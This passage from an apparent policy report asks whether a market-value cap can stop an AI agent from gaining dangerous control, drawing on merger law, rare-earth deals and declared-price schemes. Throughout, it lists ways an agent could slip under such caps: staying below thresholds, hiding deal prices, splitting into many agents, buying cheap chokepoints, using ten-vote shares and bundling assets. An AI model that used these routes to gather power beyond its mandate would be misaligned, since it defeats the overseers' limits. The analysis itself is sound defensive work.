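which is less than the $1 billion the factory is worth if its owner behaves. Someone who only wants money won't make the threat and won't pay extra for the chance to make it. The price stays at $1 billion. The customers would suffer just as much if a less cautious owner stopped deliveries.

A company that uses its power to raise prices can also lose that power, because high prices attract new suppliers, as they did after China limited rare earth exports in 2010. So a company's market value can be low partly because it keeps its prices low enough that customers stay dependent on it.

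### Secret plans

A buyer may also pay less than the asset is worth because nobody else knows how it can be used. *Strategic Factor Markets* (Barney, 1986) developed this idea to explain how companies earn unusually high profits. A strategic factor market is a market for the things a company needs to carry out a strategy, such as a brand, a patent or a whole firm.

Suppose a mine is worth $200 million to most buyers, but a carmaker has designed a motor that would make it worth $500 million. If five carmakers have the same design and expect the same sales, they will bid the price up to about $500 million, and the winner will gain almost nothing. If only one has the design and keeps it secret, it can buy the mine for a little over $200 million. Barney argues that a strategic asset is cheap only when buyers have different expectations about its future value, and that other apparent explanations,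 such as few bidders or cheaper loans, also reflect these different expectations.

Barney doubts that a company can find such bargains by studying its market, because its competitors can do the same research. It has a better chance if it studies its own skills, which others can't see as clearly. An agent with an unusual plan for gaining power has a similar advantage, because shareholders who would hold out for nearly all of the gain from a takeover can't do so if they don't know about the gain.

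Secrecy helps, but a buyer doesn't always need it. A later paper that shares Barney's main title, *Strategic factor markets*, argues that a company can profit even when everyone has the same expectations, if the asset fits better with what that company already owns than with what other bidders own. In the example, even if everyone knows about the new motor but only one carmaker can build it, the others won't bid more than $200 million. The final price then depends on how well the seller bargains. The owner of one of two rival factories is in the same position when the other comes up for sale, since only that owner would gain control of the whole supply. But a seller who understood this could hold out for much more than an ordinary buyer would pay.

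Some assets have no reliable price. *The Economics of Strategic Opportunity* connects Barney's theory to incomplete markets, in which some things people might want to trade have no market. For example, a port may be valuable only to someone who also has a railway that nobody has built yet. With no price for the railway, it's hard to work out what the port could be worth.

### Assets that nobody can buy

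In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool objected that Barney had assumed companies could buy everything they need. They pointed out that a business school known for its teaching can't buy a reputation for research. Customers' trust and dealers' loyalty also have to build up over time.

Dierickx and Cool compare an asset that a company must build up over time to the water in a bathtub. The company can change the flow from the tap at once, by spending more on research or advertising, but the level in the tub changes slowly, and some water is always leaking out. Spending twice as much for half as long usually achieves less, so a company that starts late can't fully make up for the lost time with money.

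Having some of the asset can make it easier to get more, as when a large dealer network attracts new dealers. Sometimes even the owner doesn't fully understand how the asset came about, which makes it very hard to copy. But a rival may be able to make it unnecessary. Xerox had an extensive service network for its photocopiers, and Canon undermined that advantage by designing copiers that needed less service.

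Barney replied in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1989) that these examples extend the theory rather than limit it. If several companies know how valuable a reputation will be, they will compete to build one, and the cost of doing so should rise towards its value. Dierickx and Cool accept this in a footnote.

Barney's reply seems right about profits, but it doesn't fix the problem with a market-value cap, which counts what an agent holds and not what it has spent. Suppose the cap is $1 billion, and an agent with that much spends $200 million a year for three years on a free service that millions of people come to rely on. If nobody puts a price on the service, the agent's counted holdings fall to $400 million. Its influence has grown, yet it can now buy another $600 million of assets without exceeding the cap.

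This problem is smaller when the reputation belongs to a company. Chi (1994) notes in *Trading in Strategic Resources* that a buyer can acquire the whole firm, pay for the use of its abilities, or pay it to teach them to others. A trusted company's share price includes the profits investors expect from that trust, but it counts what an owner could do by abusing the trust only as a risk.

### A buyer who wants influence

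Some buyers want something other than money. Take the factory that is worth $1 billion to a well-behaved owner, and imagine a buyer who wants to use it to force a change in the law. This buyer values the change at $10 billion. With the same 20% chance of success, the factory is worth

0.2 × ($10 billion + $1 billion) = $2.2 billion

to the buyer, even if the government seizes it in the other 80% of cases. But if everyone else at the auction is there to make money, the bidding stops at just over $1 billion.

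A second buyer who valued the same change as highly could push the price up to about $2.2 billion. If the two wanted opposite changes, each would also fear the other winning, and the price could go higher still. Something like this happened when the French food company BSN and Italy's Agnelli family fought over the mineral water company Perrier. According to Jehiel and Moldovanu, BSN helped a powerful competitor, Nestlé, take over Perrier because BSN feared the Agnellis more.

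Competition between buyers who want influence can therefore make a chokepoint expensive, but that competition may be weak when it matters most. An unusual goal attracts few competitors. Two AI agents with the same goal would have no reason to outbid each other, since either could act for both. People who oppose the goal are often numerous and scattered, so they face the problem of the 100 victims.

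### When a government bids

One way to fix that problem is for a government to bid on everyone's behalf. In July 2025, three months after China began to require export licenses for several rare earths, the US Department of Defense made a deal with MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. A filing by MP Materials (2025) lists the terms:

- The department would buy $400 million of preferred stock, with up to $350 million more to follow.
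- It would lend the company $150 million to separate heavy rare earths.
- It guaranteed a minimum price for ten years for neodymium and praseodymium, the light rare earths used in magnets.
- It would buy the magnets from a planned factory for ten years.
- It also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares later at a set price.

The US government's deal with MP Materials set a minimum price of $110 a kilogram when the price in China was below $60, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*. If the market price is below the minimum, the government pays the difference, as the Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* explains.

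MP Materials' share price rose by more than 50% in a day, to $45.23. SMM's *US DoD to Become Largest Shareholder in MP Materials* (2025) puts the increase in the company's market value at about $2.5 billion, to $7.4 billion. So the price of a strategic asset can move quickly when a buyer is willing to pay for its importance.

Much of that increase may reflect the promised public money. In the third quarter of 2026, the company produced the two metals at a rate of about 4,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, a guarantee $50 a kilogram above the market price would be worth about $200 million a year, or $2 billion over ten years before discounting. The company had been producing less in 2025, but investors expected it to grow, and the government had promised to buy its magnets too. Investors could value these payments without knowing what a shortage would cost American factories.

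The deal also shows how a buyer with a plan can pay the old price. According to MP Materials (2025), the government's preferred stock converts into ordinary shares at $30.03 each, about their price before the announcement. At that rate, $400 million buys 13.3 million shares, which were worth about $600 million by the end of that day. The government's plan had raised their value by half, but the government had fixed its price before other investors could react.

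The government's payments under the guarantee have since fallen, from $17.6 million in the second quarter of 2026 to $8.1 million in the third. MP Materials (2026) reports that it sold 1,020 tonnes of the two metals in the third quarter for $101 million, or about $99 a kilogram, and attributes part of its growth to stronger market prices. The $99 average is only a rough guide to the market price because it mixes oxides with more expensive refined metal.

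MP's market value rose because the company could help reduce someone else's leverage. Governments may not always step in like this. China had restricted rare earths in 2010, but the United States made this deal only after China did so again. The Center on Global Energy Policy suggests that rare earths were a special case, because they matter for defense and the market is small enough to support without spending too much. Similar guarantees could cost far more in larger markets. But many chokepoints are small, which helps governments. If an agent can buy a vital supplier cheaply, a government that notices in time can usually afford to outbid it or pay for an alternative.

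### Which gaps would competition close?

More bidders would help with some of these problems and do little about others.

| Why the price stays low | Would more bidders close the gap? |
| --- | --- |
| Only one buyer knows the plan | Mostly, if the new bidders have the same idea |
| Only one buyer has the assets that go with it | Mostly, if others can get those assets too |
| Only one buyer wants the influence | Yes, if others want it as much or fear that buyer enough |
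| The harm falls on many people | No, unless someone bids for all of them |
| Cashing in is illegal or too risky | No, because other profit-seeking buyers face the same risk |
| Nobody can buy the asset directly | No, though the cost of building it may rise |

The objection is strongest where several well-informed buyers want the same asset, and it gets stronger over time as people learn what the asset can do. As the price rose, an agent that had bought early would exceed a cap based on current prices. But the cap would take effect too late if the agent had already used the asset to get what it wanted.

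The last three rows are more serious, and in two of them good laws are part of the reason for the low price. Chokepoints tend to be cheaper in a country that prevents owners from exploiting them for money. This is good for customers as long as every owner wants to make money and stay out of trouble, but it also lowers the price for a buyer who doesn't care about either.

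## Do laws with money thresholds catch transfers of control?

Merger law is the closest thing to a real test of limits set in money. Many countries require companies to report a planned purchase only if the price or the companies' revenues exceed a set amount. Below that amount, the buyer can usually go ahead without notifying regulators. If price tracked power well, these unreported deals would be mostly harmless.

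### The US threshold

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Before the Act, competitors often merged quietly and fought any legal challenge afterwards. Litigation over one gas company's purchase of its only potential rival lasted 17 years. Congress exempted small deals because legislators believed that only very large mergers could do much harm, according to Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*.

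The current amounts, from the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), took effect in February 2026.

| Value of the deal | Must the companies report it? |
| --- | --- |
| Up to $133.9 million | No |
| $133.9 million to $535.5 million | Generally only if one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million |
| Over $535.5 million | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

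Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) explains that the test counts everything the buyer will hold in the target after the deal. A buyer therefore can't avoid filing by buying in installments. For listed shares, the test uses the market price or the price paid, whichever is higher, so it includes any control premium the buyer pays. But it leaves out the value of the shares the buyer won't hold. If some shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, a buyer could get a majority of the votes in a company worth almost $1.5 billion for $133.9 million, without having to report the purchase.

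The same test also catches purchases that bring no control. A stake of $134 million in a trillion-dollar company is about 0.013% of its shares. The Act therefore exempts holdings of up to 10% of the votes if the buyer keeps them purely as an investment.

Until 2001 the Act had a second trigger, based on the percentage of shares a buyer acquired. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* notes that Congress removed it in the same reform that raised the minimum deal size from $15 million to $50 million.

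### What happened when the threshold rose

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this sudden change as an experiment. Companies no longer had to report deals of roughly $15 million to $50 million, but they still had to report larger ones. Wollmann compared the two groups from 1994 to 2011, and within each group compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. A booming economy should increase all kinds of merger. The fear of an antitrust case should matter mainly to competitors, and losing that fear should matter only in the smaller group. So the effect of the reform is

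The calculation takes the growth in competitor mergers minus the growth in other mergers among newly exempt deals, then subtracts the same difference among deals that companies still had to report.

These yearly averages come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018).

| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
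| Investigations of newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Newly exempt mergers completed | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Investigations of larger deals | 286 | 250 |

Investigations of the smaller deals fell by more than 90%, while their number fell by only a quarter. Wollmann estimates that the reform led to 324 extra mergers between competitors each year. Over ten years, the companies bought in those mergers had combined sales of more than $50 billion. Excluding the software industry, or deals worth more than $150 million, barely changes the result.

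Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, reasonably questions what this proves, because Wollmann counts two companies as competitors if they have the same industry code. These codes are usually much broader than a real market, so a funeral home in Maine would count as a competitor of one in Texas. Stapp also notes that some of the extra mergers may have been good for customers. Blocked mergers were too rare to settle the matter, at about 13 a year before the reform and 9 after it.

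### A monopoly for $4 million

Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis answers much of this criticism, because it measures harm in local markets. Dialysis is a $100 billion industry in the United States, but its markets are local because patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far. A town might have two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. If the owner of one buys the other, it controls all the dialysis treatment in town, for a price far below any threshold.

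About 4,000 clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, and the buyers had to report only around half of these purchases. The FTC made the buyer give up the clinic nearly 90% of the time when a reported purchase would have left patients with very little choice, but it almost never acted when an equally harmful purchase was exempt from reporting. After exempt purchases that sharply reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share hospitalized rose 4 points from 64%.

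Drugs show a similar pattern. Feng, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Mergers that Matter*, studied purchases of patented drugs and found that prices rose by an average of 60% after deals below the reporting threshold, but hardly rose after larger ones. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* finds that the share prices of both buyers in unreported mergers and their competitors do unusually well. This is what we would expect if the market had become less competitive, since a more efficient buyer would normally hurt its rivals.

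Hospitals are an exception, because their prices rose by about the same amount after a merger whether or not they had to report it. So the deals that a money threshold exempts aren't always the worst ones, but in dialysis and drugs many of them were clearly bad.

### Staying below the line

The Act forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid reporting it, but some probably do. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below the threshold. Negotiators have some room to shift value, for example by paying less now and more later. Manipulation is hard to measure, though, because deal prices cluster at round numbers. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million and only about ten within $150,000 on either side.

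Buyers can also keep the price secret. In Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), almost 60% of more than 123,000 US mergers had no published price. After the threshold rose, deals with secret prices became nearly 50% more common relative to deals with published ones. Wollmann worked out some of the secret prices from each buyer's reported acquisition spending that year, and most were between $10 million and $100 million. Many of these companies had apparently withheld the price to avoid attention. A regulator enforcing a market-value cap would have to value thousands of private companies like these, whose owners may want to avoid scrutiny.

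### Young rivals with little revenue

Most European countries base their thresholds on revenue, which works badly when the company being bought is young. Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, when WhatsApp's latest annual revenue was about $10 million. The companies did not have to report the deal in most of Europe.

A dominant company may buy a rival to stop it from growing. Economists call this a killer acquisition if the buyer then shuts down the rival's product. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated in 2021 that 5% to 7% of the drug-company purchases they studied were killer acquisitions, and found that these were especially common just below the US threshold.

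The US test has a gap for these companies too. A business whose main assets are patents or trade secrets may have almost nothing on its balance sheet. If its sales are also small, a buyer may be able to pay up to $535.5 million for it without reporting the deal.

When a deal exceeds the threshold, the authorities can step in. In 2025 the FTC sued to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a developer of heart valves, for $945 million. According to the complaint, Edwards had completed its purchase of JenaValve's closest rival 24 hours before signing the deal. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* describes JenaValve and that rival as the only companies with clinical trials under way for this kind of device. A court halted the JenaValve purchase, and Edwards gave it up.

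Germany and Austria added tests based on purchase price in 2017. In Germany, companies must report a purchase worth more than €400 million even if the target earns very little in the country, provided the target has significant activities there and the rest of the group has enough revenue. Austria's threshold is €200 million.

The new test produced only 18 of the 2,686 reports in Germany in its first two years, and seven of those 18 were unnecessary, according to PYMNTS's *The Transaction Value Threshold in Germany*. It now brings in about 30 a year that the revenue tests would miss. Hogan Lovells' *No value in the future?* (2025) reports that one of them, a biotech deal, led to the first in-depth review under the test. So the test finds extra deals, but there is little evidence so far that it has stopped harmful ones.

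Much of the difficulty comes from the requirement that the acquired company have significant activities in Germany. In 2018, Adobe bought two software companies, Magento for $1.68 billion and Marketo for $4.75 billion. A Düsseldorf court ruled in February 2025 that the German authority had no right to review either purchase. Both companies had sold their products for about ten years, so the court thought their modest German revenue was a fair guide to their importance, whatever Adobe had paid. Four months later, Germany's top court took a much broader view of the requirement in a case about Meta. Noerr's *Opposing tendencies regarding German merger control thresholds* (2026) explains that a company can now meet it merely because it could access German consumers' data. Hirst and Crofts's *Adobe sees legal win over German M&A scrutiny* (2026) reports that the top court will also review the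 Adobe ruling.

The German government wants to widen the test to count what a target is likely to do in Germany, generally within two years, as well as what it already does there. It accepts in its bill, *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), that revenue is only partly related to a merger's effect on competition. It adds that the authority could not review Microsoft's deals with the AI companies OpenAI and Inflection because the test counts only a company's current activity in Germany. Germany's main industry association, BDI, objects in *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)* (2026) that the change would create new uncertainty.

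A market-value cap resembles the German price test more than a revenue test, which is an advantage because prices include the profits buyers expect. Buying WhatsApp would have used up $19 billion of a cap despite the company's tiny revenue. But neither a price test nor a revenue test would catch the purchase of a $4 million clinic.

### Rules that ignore the price

British ministers could originally intervene in a merger on security grounds only if the target had British revenue of more than £70 million or the merger created a large enough market share. In 2018 the government cut the revenue figure to £1 million for makers of military goods, computer hardware and quantum technology, and in 2020 it did the same for AI and two other fields. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 dropped the revenue test altogether for security reviews, because even a very small company can hold highly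 sensitive technology.

Under the Act, a buyer needs approval before its shares or votes in certain companies in sensitive sectors pass 25%, 50% or 75%. The list of sectors started with 17, including AI, energy and advanced materials. The rule applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. The government can also review smaller stakes that give a buyer material influence over a company's policy.

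An early case under the new Act involved Nexperia, the maker of two-cent chips. In 2021 it raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, Britain's largest chip factory, from 14% to 100%. The reported price was £63 million (about $87 million), just below that year's US reporting threshold of $92 million. The British government reviewed the purchase and in 2022 ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory.

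The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, has no minimum price either. Since a 2018 law, it can review even a very small stake in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must come with a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. Congress was worried about foreign investors who learned a young company's secrets without ever controlling it. (The government's golden share in U.S. Steel came out of one of the committee's reviews.)

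German competition law has a similar test for influence, although its money thresholds still apply. According to SZA's *Mandanteninformation Kartellrecht Januar 2026* (2026), the authority decided that Germany's football league had to report buying about 6.5% of the streaming service Dyn, in which two other owners held 42.5% each. The league's position was a little like that of Cleo, the small shareholder between two large ones, except that its stake and one of the larger ones add up to about 49%, just short of a majority.

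### Paying for the whole company

Takeover codes set a vote threshold for a different reason, to protect the other shareholders. Under Britain's Takeover Code, a buyer who reaches 30% of the votes must bid for all the remaining shares, at no less than the highest price the buyer paid in the past year. The votes of people who act together count as one holding. Most EU countries have a similar rule at 30% or a third, but US federal law has no such rule. The threshold is well below half because many shareholders don't vote, so 30% can be enough for control.

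The rule makes control much more expensive. In a company worth £1 billion, a 29.9% stake costs about £299 million without a premium, but a buyer who goes to 30% must be ready to pay around £1 billion for the whole company. A market-value cap would restrict control more tightly under such a rule, because an agent capped at £500 million could not safely make the offer.

The cluster of British blocks between 29% and 30% suggests that buyers have learned to stop just short of the 30% threshold. They can also make an offer that few shareholders want. In 2010 the Spanish builder ACS, which owned just under 30% of its German rival Hochtief, offered to buy the rest at little or no premium. Enough shareholders accepted to take ACS past the threshold. German law then let it buy more shares on the market without another offer, and it had a majority by the middle of 2011.

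The security laws also have limits on what they cover. An investor in an American technology company can often avoid review by forgoing a board seat and access to confidential information. In Britain, the telecoms investor Altice built a 24.5% stake in BT, just below the 25% threshold. The government had already used its power to review smaller stakes when Altice reached 18%, and had let the investment proceed.

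A buyer who stays below a control threshold has to give up something that matters, such as votes or information, but one who stays below a money threshold may give up nothing if the company is cheap anyway.

### How many harmless deals do these laws catch?

Both kinds of test catch mostly harmless deals.

| Law | Reports in a year | In-depth reviews | Government action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
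| US merger notification, year to September 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 16 |
| UK security review, year to March 2025 | 1,143 | 56 | 17 |

The US figure for government action excludes two cases against unreported deals. In both countries, the government stepped in after fewer than 2% of reports. But the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one, so the British test produces more than four times as many reports relative to the size of the economy, even though it covers only certain sectors. A control test for the whole economy would produce far more, unless it also had a money threshold to exclude sales of corner shops and family firms.

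Each report is fairly cheap. The German government estimates that an ordinary one takes 60 hours of staff time and €15,000 in legal fees, for a total cost of about €19,000. It expects a planned short form to cost about €6,000, and expects that only 2 of the 32 deals reported each year under the price test would then need a full report.

Wollmann estimates that reviewing every dialysis purchase from 1996 to 2017 would have cost the government an extra $10 million and brought benefits of $2.1 billion, mostly from people living longer. The estimate excludes the companies' own costs, but at the German rate, 2,000 extra reports would cost them less than €40 million, which is small compared with the benefits. Dialysis is an unusually strong case for more reporting, though, because a bad merger there can kill people.

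### From single deals to total wealth

A cap on total holdings would catch a series of small purchases that merger law can miss. A company that bought 100 clinics from different owners for $4 million each would end up with clinics worth $400 million without ever having to report a purchase. A cap of $300 million would stop it after 75. A cap would also apply to a company that grew without buying anyone, which merger law doesn't cover. Merger law has occasionally been extended to smaller deals. In November 2025 Germany's competition authority ordered one waste-management group to report its future mergers for three years even when they fall below the revenue threshold, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

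Merger law is stricter than a cap in one respect. A small merger that harms competition is still illegal, and the authorities can challenge it if they hear about it, whereas a cap alone allows anything below the limit. The FTC almost never acted on exempt clinic acquisitions, mainly because it didn't notice them. A regulator with only a cap would have no power to stop an agent from buying a town's last independent clinic at a price below the limit, even if it noticed the purchase.

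Reporting a deal also helps only if the reviewer looks for the right danger. Competition authorities ask whether a merger will reduce competition. If an agent with no other business in the industry bought the sole supplier of a vital part, competition would not change, and the authority would probably approve the purchase. Officials doing a security review could ask what the new owner might do with the supplier, but the American review covers only foreign buyers.

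## Can a market-value cap be repaired?

A regulator who wants to keep an agent from gaining dangerous control has to think about the cheapest way to get it. A market-value cap prevents such control only if

cap < price of the cheapest dangerous holding.

The holding can be a combination, such as two rival factories that are harmless under separate owners. The agent also needs room for its ordinary business, so

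value of useful, harmless holdings ≤ cap.

A single cap can block every dangerous holding and allow the harmless ones only if the harmless ones cost less than the cheapest dangerous one, and often they don't. A town's last independent dialysis clinic might sell for $4 million. To stop an agent from buying it, the cap would have to be below $4 million, and the agent then couldn't own $5 million of an index fund. The regulator could set a higher cap aimed only at national chokepoints, but it would still have to know what the cheapest one costs. Some forms of control would fit under any cap. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, for example, has a market value of about zero.

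The market value of a stake grows in proportion to its size, so it doesn't show the jump in control that comes with a majority of the votes. In a $10 billion company with one vote per share, 49% of the votes costs $4.9 billion at the market price and 51% costs $5.1 billion. The larger stake costs 4% more and lets its owner choose every director, while the other shareholders can outvote the owner of the smaller one. A $5 billion cap separates the two stakes only because of this company's size and share structure. The same cap lets the agent buy 51% of a $9 billion company, or a majority of the votes in a $20 billion company through ten-vote shares. It also forbids a $6 billion holding in an index fund, which would not give the agent control of any company.

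### Would a very low cap be enough?

Most agents don't need billions of dollars. An agent that books travel, for example, could probably do its job with $10,000, far less than the price of a clinic.

Some theory supports a low cap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* shows that adding options never lowers the best result an agent can expect, as long as the old options keep their value and cost nothing extra. So, under the same conditions, removing options never raises that result. Arbel and colleagues add that controlling an agent's resources gives leverage over the agent, because it can't pursue its goals without them. For example, an agent that has to ask for more money every week is easier to stop than one with savings.

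Developers have started to design tight limits of this kind. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a contract that specifies an agent's inputs, outputs, skills, resource budget, deadlines, criteria for success and conditions for ending the job. The budget covers the text the agent processes, its requests to other software and its time. The budget is separate from the inputs because a small request can lead to a lot of work.

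The regulator has to know what the task needs. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI models, puts a model in charge of a computer system and measures the gap between the resources it acquires and those it needs to succeed. This works in a test whose designers know the minimum, but nobody knows the minimum for a task like "make this shop profitable".

A $10,000 cap would block most, but not all, of the dangerous purchases described so far. The buyer who bribed 101 voters needed to show only $5,151 and spent $1.01. Internet addresses are cheap too. In the 1990s Dennis Toeppen registered Panavision.com and offered to sell it to Panavision for $13,000. An agent could also split into 400 agents with $10,000 each, which could buy the clinic together.

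The larger difficulty is that a low cap suits only modest tasks. Arbel and colleagues point out that the whole purpose of using an agent is to hand over significant decisions, and that a successful agent's resources will grow. An agent that ran a shop successfully would soon exceed a $10,000 limit through the stock it held. A very low cap is a sensible default for agents with narrow jobs, but it would forbid many of the agents that companies most want to use.

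### Five rules and three holdings

For larger agents, a regulator could change what counts towards the cap or add other limits. Applied to the three imaginary $1 billion holdings, a good rule would treat the ten-vote stake and the sole supplier as large and leave the index fund alone.

| Rule | Index fund | Ten-vote stake | Sole supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count market value | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
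| Count controlled companies in full | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Count the yearly loss the owner could cause | About zero | Depends on what the company makes | $2.3 billion, $8.3 billion or $68 billion |
| Count a price the owner declares and must sell at | About $1 billion | What control is worth to the owner | What the position is worth to the owner |
| Limit votes and sole-supplier positions separately | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if the part is on a list |

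### Counting controlled companies in full

If an agent controls a company, the regulator could count the value of the whole company instead of the value of the agent's stake. The ten-vote stake would then count as $10 billion. The rule also covers pyramids, because every company in the chain counts, though the regulator must avoid counting the same business at several levels.

It does not help with the sole supplier, whose owner already holds the whole company. The $1 billion includes everything inside the factory but not the customers' dependence on it.

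The regulator needs to know who controls each company, and an agent can try to stay just short of the law's test for control. If the test is 50%, it could hold 49% of many companies whose other shareholders are small and scattered. One way to make the jump at the threshold less abrupt is to multiply the company's value by the agent's Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often its votes would be pivotal. These are the results for a $10 billion company with one vote per share, if all the other shareholders are small.

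| Stake | Market value | Counted in full above 50% | Counted by voting power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 40% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 49% | $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 51% | $5.1 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

An agent now gains very little by stopping at 49%. But the index treats the other shareholders as voting independently, so it would understate the power of an agent with secret allies. Either version would also forbid harmless control. A majority stake in a $2 billion chain of ice cream shops would break a $1 billion cap, although customers could easily buy ice cream elsewhere.

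### Counting the damage an owner could do

The sole supplier looks much more dangerous if the regulator counts the loss its owner could cause in a year. According to the damage formula, a year-long 90% cut in deliveries would cost $2.3 billion, $8.3 billion or $68 billion of output, depending on the elasticity of substitution. With a limit of $5 billion, the owner passes in the first case and fails in the other two. Small shortages provide almost no evidence of which elasticity is correct, so the regulator would have to guess it.

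Researchers have already built a measure like this for whole countries. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) explains how it works:

1. Start with a map of which companies supply which others.
2. Divide each company's inputs into essential and non-essential ones. A company can keep producing something without the non-essential inputs.
3. Set one company's output to zero.
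4. Let the losses spread to its customers and its suppliers, then add up all the lost output.

The result is the company's economic systemic risk index. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* applied it to Hungary and found that 0.035% of companies could each affect about 23% of national production if they failed, while 99.8% would each affect less than 1%. In an economy of 100,000 companies, a regulator would then have about 200 to watch closely, which seems manageable.

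Getting the data is harder. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* argues that nothing can substitute for a full map of suppliers and customers. Even a full map can miss the imaginary company that is the only maker of a vital part. The 2025 paper gives every company a single product, defined by its industry code, so this company would look much like any other with the same code.

The regulator also can't just add up the losses from each company, because one owner of two rival suppliers can do far more harm than two separate owners. It would have to test combinations, and 100,000 companies form about five billion pairs.

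A supplier could try to lower its score by citing a competitor that barely operates, and customers who disliked an owner could exaggerate how much they depended on it. Even with accurate information, water companies and power grids would score high, though they do great good as long as they keep running. A regulator that barred an agent from owning any asset with a large potential loss would therefore rule out much of the infrastructure the agent might run well.

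A yearly loss is also a different kind of quantity from a market value, so adding the two makes little sense. The loss would need its own limit, and someone would have to decide how much potential damage is too much.

### Prices that owners set themselves

In the 1960s the economist Arnold Harberger suggested a way to make owners reveal what their property is worth to them. *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* (Posner and Weyl, 2016) revived the idea and extended it to nearly everything people own. Each owner declares a price, pays a yearly tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Posner notes in a short post with the same title that an owner who declared a house to be worth 1 cent would soon have to sell it at that price.

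The tax keeps owners from declaring too much. Suppose there is a 7% chance each year that someone will buy an asset at its declared price. Adding $1 to the price then brings the owner 7 cents a year on average. A 7% tax takes those 7 cents back, so the owner has no reason to declare more than the asset is worth to them. Owners declare more than that if the tax rate is lower than the chance of a sale, and less if it is higher. Getting the rate wrong is a practical risk. Fennell notes in *Property Attachments* that when Taiwan used declared values for both land tax and compulsory purchase, owners declared too little, as theory predicts when the tax rate is higher than the chance of losing the land.

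Declared prices could capture value that market prices miss. The factory in the earlier example is worth $1 billion to an ordinary owner and $2.2 billion to a buyer who wants to use it to force a change in the law. A $1 billion cap on market value lets this buyer keep the factory. If the cap applied to declared values instead, the buyer could declare no more than $1 billion, and anyone worried about the plan could force its sale at that price.

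The scheme works less well if the cap lets the agent declare a high price. Suppose the cap is $2 billion and the agent declares a price of $1.8 billion for the factory. A customer who buys it pays $800 million more than it is worth in ordinary use. If a shutdown would cost the customers $8.3 billion, split equally among them, one of them will pay that extra amount only if there are ten or fewer. With eleven or more, each would lose less than $800 million and would rather someone else paid. So the scheme protects the customers only if there are few of them and at least one can raise the money and buy the factory in time.

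A sudden sale can be very disruptive, so Posner and Weyl would let owners delay a handover, perhaps for a year or two if they had announced the period in advance. This is reasonable for a family that has to move house, but an owner with a chokepoint could use the delay to make threats. Five weeks without cheap chips was enough to bring two governments into negotiations.

Worse, a duty to sell helps anyone who wants to acquire a chokepoint. Posner and Weyl see an advantage in letting a developer buy many plots at posted prices without first alerting the owners, but an agent with a secret plan could buy factories the same way. Posner and Weyl considered a milder worry, that rich people would torment their enemies by buying things the enemies love, and replied that owners could protect such things cheaply by posting a high price, since the tax on them would be low. That works only if the owner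 knows the asset needs protection, and the owner of a small parts factory might not know.

For companies, the proposal addresses the jump at 50% by making the price per share rise as a buyer approaches control. A shareholder could declare a higher price for each extra share the buyer takes. Suppose 100 million people own three shares each and ask $10 for the first, $13 for the second and $16 for the third. Someone who wants a third of the company can buy everyone's first share for $1 billion. Someone who wants 51% must also buy 53 million of the second shares and pays about $1.7 billion in total, instead of about $1.5 billion at a flat $10.

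Posner and Weyl concede in a footnote that this is unlikely to work well when each shareholder has a tiny chance of being pivotal. The tax rate would have to be almost exactly right, because a small shareholder who declares a careless price hardly affects whether a takeover succeeds. They expect a specially designed vote to work better in such cases and would combine it with declared prices only where shareholders have a moderate chance of being pivotal.

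Declared prices also leave out harm to people who own nothing the buyer wants. In Fennell's example, five friends live next to each other, and one of them values his home at $400,000 with his friends there and $100,000 without them. A developer buys the other four homes at their declared prices. The fifth friend loses $300,000 and gets nothing. Fennell suggests letting owners in his position force the developer to buy their homes too. A town that depended on a factory would need a similar right against whoever bought the factory, but it is hard to say what the town would sell.

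An agent could make its chokepoint expensive to take by bundling it with other assets. Posner and Weyl let owners list things together, so that nobody can buy the left shoe without the right. They expect owners to bundle only what belongs together, because a large bundle is harder to sell. But an agent that wanted to keep its chokepoint would want the bundle to be hard to sell, so it could tie a vital patent to equipment that nobody else could use.

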